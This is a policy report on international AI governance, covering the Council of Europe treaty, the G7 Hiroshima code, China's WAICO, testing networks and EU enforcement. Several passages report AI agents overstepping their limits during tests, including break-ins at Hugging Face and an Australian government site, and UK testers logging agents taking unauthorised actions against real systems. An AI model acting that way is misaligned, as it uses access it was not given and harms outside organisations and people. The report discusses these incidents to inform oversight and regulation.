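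### What the Framework Convention requires of governments

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries. It is separate from the EU, although all 27 EU countries belong to it. It runs the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. In September 2024, in Vilnius, it opened for signature the first international treaty on AI, the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Council of Europe, 2024).

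The treaty covers everything that people do with an AI system, from design to retirement, if it could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Governments that join must uphold seven principles:

- human dignity and individual autonomy
- transparency and oversight
- accountability and responsibility
- equality and non-discrimination
- privacy and the protection of personal data
- reliability
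- safe innovation, for example through supervised trials of new systems

Each government decides how to apply these principles in its own law. The wording is loose and often includes "as appropriate", so two countries could meet the same commitment in very different ways.

Article 16, which contains the duty most relevant to AI safety, requires governments to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures should be stricter where harm is more severe or more likely, and they must continue throughout a system's life. They must include monitoring, written records and, where appropriate, tests before first use and after any major change. Each government must also consider whether to ban or suspend particular uses.

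The treaty does not mention biological weapons or loss of control. A lawyer could still argue that Article 16 covers them, because the right to life is the most basic human right. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey over a methane explosion that killed 39 people at an Istanbul rubbish tip, because officials had known of the danger and failed to act. A government that knew a model could help someone start an epidemic, and did nothing, would be in a similar position. This reading is reasonable, but the drafters seem to have been thinking mainly of automated decisions about benefits, jobs and policing.

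The rules on remedies fit those everyday cases best. Under Article 14, governments must make sure that officials keep or obtain records of AI systems that could significantly affect people's rights. People affected must get enough information to challenge a decision and must be able to complain to an authority. Under Article 15, governments should try to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine. These rules would help someone who had lost a disability benefit because of a faulty algorithm, but they would not help prevent a disaster, since people can use a remedy only after the harm.

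The treaty leaves enforcement mostly to the countries that join it. Each must have an independent body to oversee compliance. The members would also meet as a Conference of the Parties, which can discuss problems, hold public hearings and recommend how to interpret the treaty. A country must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference cannot fine anyone, and the treaty gives the European Court of Human Rights no new powers. A government that ignored the treaty would mainly face questions from other governments, although its own courts might enforce its commitments.

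### The choice over private companies

The treaty's value for AI safety depends largely on how it applies to private companies. Governments must apply it to their own public authorities and to companies working on the authorities' behalf. For other companies, Article 3 lets a government either apply the treaty's principles and duties or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks those companies create.

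The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists three declarations on how the treaty applies to companies. Norway chose to apply the treaty's full duties to them. The EU did the same and will carry out those duties mainly through its AI Act, so the treaty adds little for companies that sell there. Ukraine chose other measures. The remaining signatories can wait to choose until they ratify, and a government may change its choice later.

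The option was a compromise. The United States and some of its allies reportedly wanted a treaty that covered only public authorities by default, while the EU wanted companies included. Critics consider it a loophole because "appropriate" has no fixed meaning. A government could plausibly count a voluntary code, such as the G7's Hiroshima code, among its measures.

The loophole has limits, though. Governments that join may not ignore private companies altogether, and each has to explain its measures to the others in its reports. A country with no policy on frontier developers would have to say so. Without the compromise, the United States would probably not have signed, and the others would have had a stricter treaty that covered fewer of the important companies. The stricter treaty would have been the worse choice in 2024, when American ratification was unlikely but still imaginable. It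 looks better now, because the United States has shown no interest in ratifying and the others are left with the weaker text.

### National security, defence and research

Article 3 also contains three exemptions. The treaty does not cover national defence. A government need not apply the treaty to work that protects its national security, although that work must still respect international law. Research and development on systems "not yet made available for use" is exempt unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

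The first two exemptions apply to activities, not models. An army could use a general-purpose model without following the treaty, while a hospital in the same country using the same model would be covered. The gap is still large, because armies and intelligence services have some of the strongest reasons to use AI in dangerous ways, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a government is invoking national security honestly. Few countries would have signed without these exemptions, and the Council of Europe's 1949 statute excludes defence from its remit in any case.

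The research exemption is more of a problem for AI safety, since some of the worst accidents could happen before a model's release. The break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing its agents, would probably fall under the exception to the exemption, because access to another company's systems can expose people's private data. But OpenAI had not meant the test to affect anyone outside the company, so if an inspector had asked beforehand, it could have said in good faith that the testing was exempt. The treaty would therefore have applied most clearly after the damage was done.

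Developers also often use a new model internally before releasing it. The treaty does not settle whether such a model is already "available for use", and a company would have an interest in saying that it is not.

The critics are right that the treaty leaves out a good deal of frontier AI, including much of the period in which a developer could most easily stop a dangerous model. It does cover models after release, if governments make full use of the treaty. The treaty sets only a minimum, so governments that join can also go further. Britain, for example, could ratify it and pass its own law requiring safety tests during training. The conference could help by recommending that members treat any test of an agent with internet access as one that might affect people's rights.

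### Signatures, ratifications and the American position

By late October 2026, 20 countries and the EU had signed the treaty, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Fifteen of the 20 belong to the Council of Europe, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The EU signed on behalf of its 27 countries, so the signatures cover 47 countries, including every G7 member.

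As of early December 2026, only the EU appears to have ratified the convention. It did so on 15 May 2026 at a ministers' meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. The EU's should count as one of the five, since the treaty's text refers to "signatories" and the EU is one. But the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so three of the other four must come from member countries. After the fifth ratification, there is a three-month waiting period, and the treaty takes effect on the first day of the following month. If four countries ratified before the end of December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

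That is unlikely, because most governments change their laws before they ratify. Switzerland decided to join in February 2025 and gave its officials until the end of 2026 to draft the necessary laws for public consultation. When the treaty takes effect, its first members may be small countries. Iceland, Moldova, Montenegro and Uruguay would be enough to complete the five ratifications it needs, and none of them has a frontier developer. Britain's ratification would matter more because Google DeepMind is based there.

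The United States signed the treaty on the first day, 5 September 2024, under President Biden, and its signature was still listed in October 2026. The Trump administration does not appear to have sent the treaty to the Senate or announced a withdrawal. The United States has only a signatory's limited duty, which it could end by sending a letter. Trump did this in 2019 with the Arms Trade Treaty, which the United States had signed under President Obama.

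The administration has not explained why he has not done the same here, but an unratified treaty that is not in force places no burden on it. This could change once the treaty takes effect and the conference starts to interpret it. A later president could use the signature to go to the Senate without reopening the negotiations. Until then, other governments would be wrong to count the United States as a supporter.

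### The countries that did not write these texts

Most of the world had no part in drafting either document. Seven governments and the EU wrote the Hiroshima code. A wider group negotiated the treaty, including all 46 Council of Europe members, the EU, the Holy See and ten other countries, according to Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety*. Five of those ten were Latin American, but none was African, and neither China nor India took part. The negotiators also heard from 68 representatives of companies, universities, civil society and international organisations.

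Other countries can join later. The Friends Group is open to any government that supports the principles, and the treaty allows the Council of Europe to invite countries that did not help to draft it, if every existing member agrees. But countries that join late have to accept the text as it stands. A government that wanted the Hiroshima code to cover access to computing power more fully would have to persuade the G7 to reopen it.

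The Council of Europe's earlier treaty on cybercrime, from 2001, now has about 80 members, including Brazil, Ghana, Nigeria and the United States, because membership gives their police help from abroad with electronic evidence. India stayed out, partly because it had no part in the drafting. Russia also refused to join and pressed for a UN treaty on the same subject, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Countries will evidently accept rules that others wrote if membership is useful to them, but large countries can hold out for a text of their own.

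The AI treaty offers newcomers less. Kenya, for example, can copy the treaty's rules on risk assessment and remedies without joining, and joining would not give it access to any new models, test results or company files. The treaty does commit its members to exchange information about AI's effects on human rights, including risks found in research or at private companies. If Britain and the EU used this clause to share what their officials learn from testing frontier models, poorer countries would have a much better reason to join.

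## Do these efforts reinforce one another or compete?

The efforts are mostly complementary in design. The UN reviews evidence and brings every government together, the G7 questions companies, the Council of Europe writes law, and China offers poorer countries technology and training. But they have few working links, and they compete for officials' time and increasingly for members. In August 2026 the American government was preparing to tell its partners that they could not join both its AI coalition and China's new organisation. For AI safety, the gaps between the efforts are a bigger problem than the overlaps, because none of them yet requires anyone to report or fix a failure that crosses borders.

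### The efforts side by side

China's main initiative outside the UN is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it launched in July 2026. China has also published an action plan, and in October a forum in Xiong'an issued a "vision" for global governance that includes AI.

| | Members | Legal force | Addressed to | Risks covered | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Dialogue | All 193 UN members | None | Governments | Civilian AI in general; the panel has studied loss of control | None |
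| Hiroshima Process | The G7 and its Friends Group, 66 in all | Voluntary | Companies and other organisations | Weapons, hacking, self-copying models, privacy, copyright | Companies' own reports, which the OECD does not verify |
| Framework Convention | 20 countries and the EU have signed; only the EU has ratified | Binding on those that ratify, once in force | Governments, which choose how to cover companies | Harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | National oversight bodies; reports to other members |
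| WAICO | 38 countries have signed | A treaty that sets up an organisation | Governments | Mainly unequal access; safety in general terms | None announced |
| China's action plan and the Xiong'an Vision | None | None | All countries | Access, misuse, human control | None |

Nothing in the table creates a legal duty to prevent dangers such as AI help with biological weapons. The G7's code has the most specific list of dangers but is voluntary, and the Framework Convention, which will bind governments, does not mention those dangers.

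### China's institutions outside the UN

China published its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* on 26 July 2025. Most of its 13 points are about development, including computing infrastructure, data, open-source software and the use of AI in industry. The point on safety calls for risk assessments, stricter management of riskier systems, and sharing of information about threats. These measures are sensible, but the plan sets no thresholds or deadlines for them. Another point supports the UN's scientific panel and dialogue, which the General Assembly created a month later.

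Premier Li Qiang proposed the new organisation the same day, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries signed two weeks later, CCTV reported, and the total had reached 38 by November.

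A council of members will make WAICO's decisions and a secretariat will carry them out. Any state may join. Its three priorities are to build capacity in developing countries, match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and support the UN. These details come from *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, which represents European standards bodies in China. SESEC also lists the first 37 members, which include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and 13 African countries, but no member of the G7 or the EU. It cites a Chinese estimate that they account for nearly half of the world's land and population. Their share of the population is closer to two fifths, and more than 40% of those people live in China.

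WAICO does not yet seem to be doing much. China was the first to ratify the agreement, through a decision of its legislature on 6 November 2026, and three days later its foreign ministry still described the organisation as in preparation, Xinhua reported. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November, according to the Russian state news channel Vesti.

The Xiong'an Vision carries much less weight. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs hosted the forum, which nearly 400 people attended, according to Xinhua's *China hosts global governance forum to pool wisdom for better future* (2026). The participants, who included academics and business people, issued the text in their own name, so it commits no government. They wanted the UN to be the core platform for governing AI and people to keep AI under control at all times, and they compared AI to a fine horse that should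 run both fast and steadily. The full text, in Xinhua's *2026全球治理论坛（雄安）发布《论坛愿景文件》* (2026), does not mention WAICO.

### Does China want to support the UN or replace it?

China presents all of this as support for the UN. Secretary-General Guterres seemed to accept that when he attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of a 2023 Chinese initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China also works inside the UN, where it and Zambia lead a group of countries interested in AI capacity-building.

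Others are less sure that these efforts reinforce one another. SESEC sees WAICO as the product of years of Chinese effort to shape alternative institutions instead of accepting existing rules. The Chinese business outlet Caixin Global (2026) notes that WAICO operates outside the UN system and sees in it an ambition to lead on standards and infrastructure.

Both readings can be right, because they concern different parts of WAICO's work. Training and cheap models for poorer countries would help the UN, whose own fund for this purpose does not yet exist. WAICO's work on standards, however, could conflict with existing efforts. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's functions. The ITU and other bodies already write AI standards,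 and a rival set could leave a Kenyan hospital with equipment that meets WAICO's standards but cannot exchange data with equipment built to existing standards.

WAICO's members don't yet act as a bloc. Zambia, a founding member, abstained on Russia's AI draft at the UN in November. Vietnam and Kenya belong to both WAICO and the Hiroshima Friends Group, and Georgia has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe's treaty. These governments apparently see no contradiction, and so far there is none, because no text forbids what another requires.

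### The case for several forums

Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions with no clear hierarchy. Robert Keohane and David Victor, in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), argued that a regime complex can work better than a single comprehensive treaty. Governments can choose different rules for different parts of a problem and change one without reopening the others.

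Later events partly supported them. The UN climate talks had made little progress on hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerator coolants that warm the planet. In 2016 governments agreed to phase them down under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer. The US Senate, which seldom approves environmental treaties, consented in 2022 by 69 votes to 27.

The problems AI raises are at least as varied as those of climate change. Testing whether a model helps people make a pathogen takes a few specialists with access to the model, while a person who has wrongly lost a benefit needs an appeals office. *Moving beyond competition* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2026) favours a framework that deals with AI domain by domain. The existing efforts already divide the work a little like this, although nobody planned it. Seven governments could agree on a list of dangers that 193 would probably have weakened.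 The OECD could revise its questionnaire 15 months after opening it, which would be very fast for a treaty.

There is less evidence from AI that one forum takes over a task when another gets stuck. Neither the OECD nor the UN's panel has taken up the common risk thresholds that the summits left unfinished. There has been slightly more progress on incident reporting. After governments left it out of the Global Dialogue, the United States and China agreed on a channel, but other countries get nothing from it. More forums create more chances to take up a task, but someone must still be willing to do it.

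### The case against

In *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007), Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs made the best-known argument on the other side, that powerful states benefit from fragmentation because they can move a subject to whichever forum suits them and leave when weaker states gain influence there. Weaker states find it harder to follow many negotiations and to trade support on one issue for concessions on another.

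Intellectual property is a clear example. In the 1980s developing countries had a majority in the UN agency for patents and copyright. The United States and its allies moved the subject to trade talks, where they could offer access to their markets and threaten tariffs. The resulting 1994 agreement required most developing countries to grant patents on medicines, which many had not done before.

American policy on AI fits this pattern fairly well. The United States has supported voluntary texts, left the Council of Europe's treaty unratified and opposed the UN panel. But a dislike of binding rules would also explain the first two choices, though not opposition to the panel, which cannot bind anyone. China also favours forums that suit it, namely the UN, where developing countries have a majority, and an organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai.

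The rivalry became more open in August 2026. According to 박 (2026), in *美, 한국 등 35개국에 "中 AI 진영과 양다리 안돼"*, the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed a joint statement on AI with the United States in June, including Japan, South Korea and Australia. In the draft, it warned them that they would be shut out of Pax Silica, the American coalition on supplies of chips, minerals and AI models, if they also joined China's coalition. An official summed up the warning as "you can't have both". Only Kazakhstan was known to belong to both. The department had not sent the letter by mid-August and could still have changed it, but AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026) also describes a plan to make dozens of countries choose.

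If the United States carries out this threat, a small country will no longer be able to get chips from one forum and training from another, which removes much of the case for having several forums. The UN would also become more useful, as one of the few places where members of both camps could still compare rules.

The UN's network of centres, UNESCO, WAICO and an academy that the World Bank announced at a Friends Group meeting all offer, or plan to offer, help or training to developing countries. Some overlap in training does little harm, because most of those countries have far too few trained officials. Duplicate meetings and forms are a heavier burden on small ministries.

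The evidence on exclusion is mixed. The Advisory Body counted 118 countries outside the main initiatives, but that was before WAICO brought some of them into an AI organisation for the first time. WAICO has at least 13 African members, while the Hiroshima Friends Group had three in October 2025. On those figures, 39 of Africa's 54 countries belonged to neither. Membership also doesn't guarantee influence, since a country whose AI programme depends on Chinese equipment may hesitate to vote against China in WAICO's council.

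A single organisation would not necessarily be better. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared AI with earlier cases and found that a central body could save effort and help poorer countries take part, but could also be slow and brittle. They also found that a badly designed one might be worse than fragmentation. The last six years support their caution, because if governments had put all their AI work into one body by 2024, the United States could now be obstructing all of it.

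### A failure in Kenya

A hypothetical case shows how the instruments would work together. Suppose an American company builds an AI agent that Canada's foreign ministry uses to manage cash payments to 50,000 households during a drought in northern Kenya. The agent misreads an updated register and stops paying 8,000 of the households. Nobody notices for six weeks, and some children become seriously malnourished.

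While the company is building the agent, the Hiroshima code recommends that it test for risks and publish what the agent cannot do. The company may have described its tests to the OECD, which would not have checked them. The Framework Convention does not apply, because the United States has not ratified it and it is not in force. The UN's resolutions recommend safe development, but only American law binds the company.

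The Framework Convention would cover the ministry's use of the agent, since a ministry is a public authority. Canada would have to assess the risks, monitor the system and keep records if it ratified the treaty, but so far it has only signed it. Canada's directive on automated decisions already requires federal departments to assess a system's impact before they use it, and would impose some of the same duties if officials accept that it covers an aid programme abroad.

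Kenya, where the harm happens, has the least protection. It belongs to the Friends Group and WAICO, but neither appears to give injured people a way to complain, and Canada is not in WAICO. Kenya has not signed the Framework Convention. Even if Canada had ratified it, lawyers could dispute whether the convention's remedies cover people abroad, because human rights treaties mainly protect people in a state's own territory or under its control.

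The families could try a Kenyan court. In 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed content moderators to pursue claims against Meta in Kenya, so the American company might have to defend a claim there too. If the company had no assets in Kenya, the families would still need an American court to enforce an award. Canada's ministry would probably claim the immunity that states have in each other's courts.

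If a company's AI model failed in one country, other countries might never learn of it. The Hiroshima code encourages the company to share information about incidents, but the Global Dialogue has no system for receiving reports. The Scientific Panel could write about the case once the facts were public. The OECD compiles a database of AI incidents from news stories, so the case would probably appear there if journalists covered it. If the company sold the same model in Europe, the EU's AI Act might oblige it to report the failure to Brussels, even if no European was involved.

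Aid agreements and purchase contracts can close the worst of these gaps without a new forum. Canada and Kenya's aid agreement could require Canada to keep records of any AI system it uses, report failures within days and compensate people who lose payments. In its purchase contract, Canada could then require the company to provide the same records and warn it promptly of failures.

### How the efforts connect

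The most useful link so far is a shared definition of an AI system, which the Council of Europe and the EU, in its AI Act, both took almost word for word from the OECD. A company can therefore use one test to decide whether all three bodies' standards apply. The UN's panel uses its own definition, but this causes no legal problems because the panel makes no rules.

The texts behind these efforts often refer to one another, mostly politely. WAICO has promised to help carry out the Global Digital Compact, and the OECD's first questionnaire asked companies about the UN's development goals. Differences in tone are sometimes more revealing. In the Framework Convention's preamble, governments recognised the value of extending cooperation to other states "that share the same values". According to SESEC, WAICO's founders instead emphasised respect for national sovereignty and the diversity of civilisations.

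Some people and organizations, notably Yoshua Bengio and the OECD, work on more than one of these efforts. In September 2024 the OECD and the UN's technology office agreed to work together on assessing AI's risks and opportunities. None of these links connects the Western efforts to WAICO, so governments that belong to both sides, such as Kenya's, are left to carry information between them.

The legal scholars at EJIL: Talk! see the Global Dialogue as a place to connect the other forums. They think governments could use it to compare their approaches and, where appropriate, make them compatible, without expecting it to replace the G7, the G20 or the OECD. This would fit the Dialogue's mandate. Because the Dialogue has no power over the other forums, neither Washington nor Beijing would have to accept a higher authority.

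The co-chairs of the May 2027 meeting would get more from a specific case like the one in Kenya than from a general comparison, which could easily fill two days with speeches. They could ask the OECD, the Council of Europe and WAICO to explain in writing who should warn whom after such a failure, and how quickly, and could then publish the answers side by side.

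## What could countries coordinate on without the United States and China in the lead?

Other countries could test AI models together, share reports of accidents, set conditions for selling AI in their markets and train more regulators without waiting for the United States or China. They already do some of this. They could not limit how powerful models become, because they host hardly any of the companies that build them. Their strongest tool is the European Union's power to fine developers and keep models off its market, which it gained in August 2026 and does not appear to have used yet. They are much less likely to build a frontier model together, since it could cost hundreds of times more than European governments and companies have offered so far.

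### What the rest of the world has

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which relies on customs and production records, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for the rest of the world. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that the rest of the world will still have only about 16% in 2031.

| | United States | China | Everyone else |
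|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| Computing power in the 500 largest known clusters (UN Scientific Panel) | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable models of 2025 (UN Scientific Panel) | 55% | 33% | 12% |
| Forecast computing power in 2031 (Europe 2031) | 69% | 15% | 16% |

"Notable" is a looser label than "frontier". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the threshold in a Californian law, which counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The paper estimates that neither Mistral in France nor Cohere in Canada had reached it by July 2026. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. A coalition of every country except the United States and China would therefore cover about a fifth of the computing power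 and almost none of the frontier developers.

China builds models close to the frontier with about 10% of the world's AI computing power, but this doesn't show that other countries could compete with their 18%. Dozens of countries share that 18%, and American companies own part of it. Epoch AI estimates that five of those companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. China's official share also understates what it uses, because its companies rent machines abroad and use smuggled chips.

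The absence of the United States and China matters most for any attempt to stop dangerous development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, treats their participation as essential. A coalition that bound only its own members would leave more than 80% of AI computing power unrestricted. Other countries look much stronger as customers, since the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce roughly 30% of the world's economic output, slightly more than the United States.

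### Testing models together

The network of AI institutes is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The United Kingdom coordinates it, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

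In a joint test, the institutes choose a model and a set of tasks and agree on settings, such as how many attempts the model gets. Each institute then runs the tests, and they compare scores and look for the cause of any difference. The settings matter because an AI agent that fails a hacking task when given one attempt might succeed when given ten. Two careful institutes using different settings could therefore give their governments opposite advice about the same model.

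The network has held three of these exercises:

- **November 2024:** American, British and Singaporean testers led a trial on Llama 3.1, a model whose weights Meta had published.
- **February 2025:** Singapore, Japan and Britain led a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).
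- **July 2025:** The same three countries led a test of AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, as described in the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

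The published participant lists for the two 2025 exercises name nine of the network's ten members, all but the United States. The United States did host a network meeting in San Diego that December, and its institute promised in NIST (2026) to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. So the network can evidently run tests without American leadership, although the Americans may still influence its methods.

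In 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on best practice, which explains to outside evaluators how to choose tests, draw out a model's full abilities, make results comparable and keep records. They plan to cover AI agents in more detail next. Governments need an agreed testing method before they can agree on limits. Without one, a rule such as "no model may score above 50% on this hacking test" would mean something different in each country.

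The institutes can test any model with published weights, including most of the leading Chinese ones, without asking its developer or government. To test closed American models, they need the company's cooperation, and Britain has had a good deal of it. Schwab and colleagues report that the British institute recorded 19 events in ten test runs in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. These events show that badly contained tests can themselves do harm, so a new institute should probably not start with the most capable agents.

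If Washington told American companies to stop sharing unreleased models, the other nine members could not replace that access. They also have little power to act on a bad result. Almost none of the evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues studied has authority over AI developers.

### Sharing reports of incidents

Willing governments could set up a system for reporting AI incidents fairly cheaply. They would agree on a short list of events to report, such as an AI agent entering a computer system without permission, the theft of a model's weights, or a model giving someone real help with a weapon. Companies and victims would report these events to a national authority within a fixed number of days. The authority would remove trade secrets and anything an attacker could use, then send the report to a shared office, which would look for patterns and warn the other members. European countries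 have exchanged warnings about unsafe food in a similar way since 1979.

Parts of such a system exist. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, but it relies heavily on news stories, and journalists never hear of many accidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

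California also requires reports from frontier developers, so a coalition might learn something from the state even if the federal government stayed out. But the Californian and European laws use different categories of harm, according to research that Schwab and colleagues summarise. Neither law requires companies to report near misses or provides a way to add up related incidents that are too small to count individually. A shared list would have to do both, because a dozen failed escapes by AI systems could be the best warning of a successful one.

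The newest political support for this came on 9 November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron gathered governments and companies in Paris. The signatories of Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) agreed that quick results were urgently needed in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification" and promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models. According to Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, the first signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, ten companies, and four research and civil-society groups.

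The ten companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so a coalition can get promises from American companies even when their government stays away. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Google or Meta. The signatories also promised to have ways of shutting their systems down. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained the text lacks enforcement. CeSIA is right, since the signatories face no penalty if they do nothing. The Call will be more useful if the six governments specify which form companies should use for "incident reporting", when to submit it and where to send it.

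Without the United States and China, the main gap would be information about accidents at AI laboratories. Reports from victims could fill part of it. Hugging Face found OpenAI's agent in its own systems and announced the break-in, and a company in a member country could do the same. But victims can only report what they notice, and Australia did not know for months that an agent had entered a government website. An accident that stays inside a laboratory in California or Hangzhou has no outside victim to report it. Washington and Beijing might tell each other about such an accident through their incident channel, but other countries would not be informed that way.

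### Conditions on selling in Europe

Only the EU has binding rules with real force over foreign developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A rich developer with sales of $50 billion could pay the maximum fine of $1.5 billion, but losing its European customers would cost it much more over time.

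The first cases concern the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. In October the Commission asked both companies for details, including whether the agents had affected any organisation in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

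The Commission may have trouble applying the AI Act to the two companies' accidents, because they happened during tests and the Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as a planned trial of a system, which does not describe an escaped agent well. However, the Act also requires developers of the riskiest models to assess dangers that come from development as well as from use. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to do this. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disputed the Act's reach in October.

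If the Commission loses this argument, Europe's rules will mostly apply after a company has built and tested a model. The rules would still help against misuse but would do little about accidents during training.

Researchers also disagree about whether European rules change how companies behave elsewhere. After the EU passed its data protection law, companies rebuilt their systems to comply and often found it cheaper to use the same systems everywhere. Christoph, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, argues that AI is different because a company can sell one model worldwide and write extra documents only for Europe. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that customising a model for each market would be expensive.

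Both are probably right, but about different rules. A company can easily publish a risk report in Brussels but not in Nairobi, or block certain questions only for European users. But if it tests whether a model helps with biological weapons before a European launch, the result is relevant to users everywhere, and if it makes the model safer in training, every customer gets the safer model. A coalition that wants to protect people outside its borders should therefore focus its conditions on testing, training and securing model weights.

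Other countries could strengthen this leverage by setting the same conditions and accepting each other's test results, so that a developer would need only one set of tests for six or seven markets. They would have to pass laws first. Schwab and colleagues looked at provisions on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer and found that only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the 20 requires developers to have their models evaluated.

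Companies and the American government can push back against regulation abroad. Meta held some models back from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation. Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thinks discriminate against American companies. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks enforcement of the AI Act against frontier developers is politically fragile for reasons like these. The Commission's decision on OpenAI and Anthropic will be a good test of his view.

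The EU cannot control a model that a company never sells there. An American laboratory could build a dangerous system and use it only for its own research. A Chinese developer with no European business could publish a model's weights, and Europeans could download them whatever the Commission ordered.

### Building a model together

On 22 September 2026 Macron told the UN General Assembly that nobody wants to be a vassal of the great powers. He proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build an advanced open-source model (정, 2026, *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*). The governments would have to agree on a budget and a host, let one team use their computers, hire researchers away from much richer companies, and train and test the model. They would then publish its weights so that every member could run it without anyone's permission.

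The closest example so far is the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit laboratory that Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December. According to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it will start with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD, have promised €800 million of that over five years. The participating countries plan to add 100 million hours of chip time a year.

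About 11,400 chips running all year would deliver a hundred million chip-hours. The world had the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If the initiative's chips are also H100s, its share is less than 0.1%.

An H100 running at 40% of its top speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. A full year's allocation would be about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, just enough to train one model above California's threshold, with nothing left for experiments. Newer chips would allow a few times more computation. The laboratory says it wants to look beyond large language models and pursue research that is too long-term for investors. Such research is a sensible use of a small computing budget, but it is not the model Macron described.

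Leicht has estimated that a frontier laboratory outside the United States would need $500 billion from a coalition able to resist American pressure, according to guywj's *The Future's Not Set*. Leicht was responding to the American export controls on Anthropic's Fable model, which had shown other governments how quickly they could lose access. He told Reed (2026) that the idea was promising but probably wouldn't happen. guywj worries that such a high price becomes an excuse for doing nothing.

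Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about money. Five American companies are expected to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, enough to spend the European laboratory's starting budget in less than a day. Brookings suggests concentrating on sensitive and regulated uses, where customers care more about security and control than about price. A hospital or tax office often doesn't need the best model, and a coalition could plausibly build one that is good enough.

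*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) mainly proposes an American-led project with allies, but it describes a joint project by the allies without the United States as a credible alternative. This project could combine Dutch and East Asian chip-making, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Withholding these from the Americans would also slow them down. But Taiwan, Japan and South Korea would be taking an enormous risk, because they depend on the United States for protection against China.

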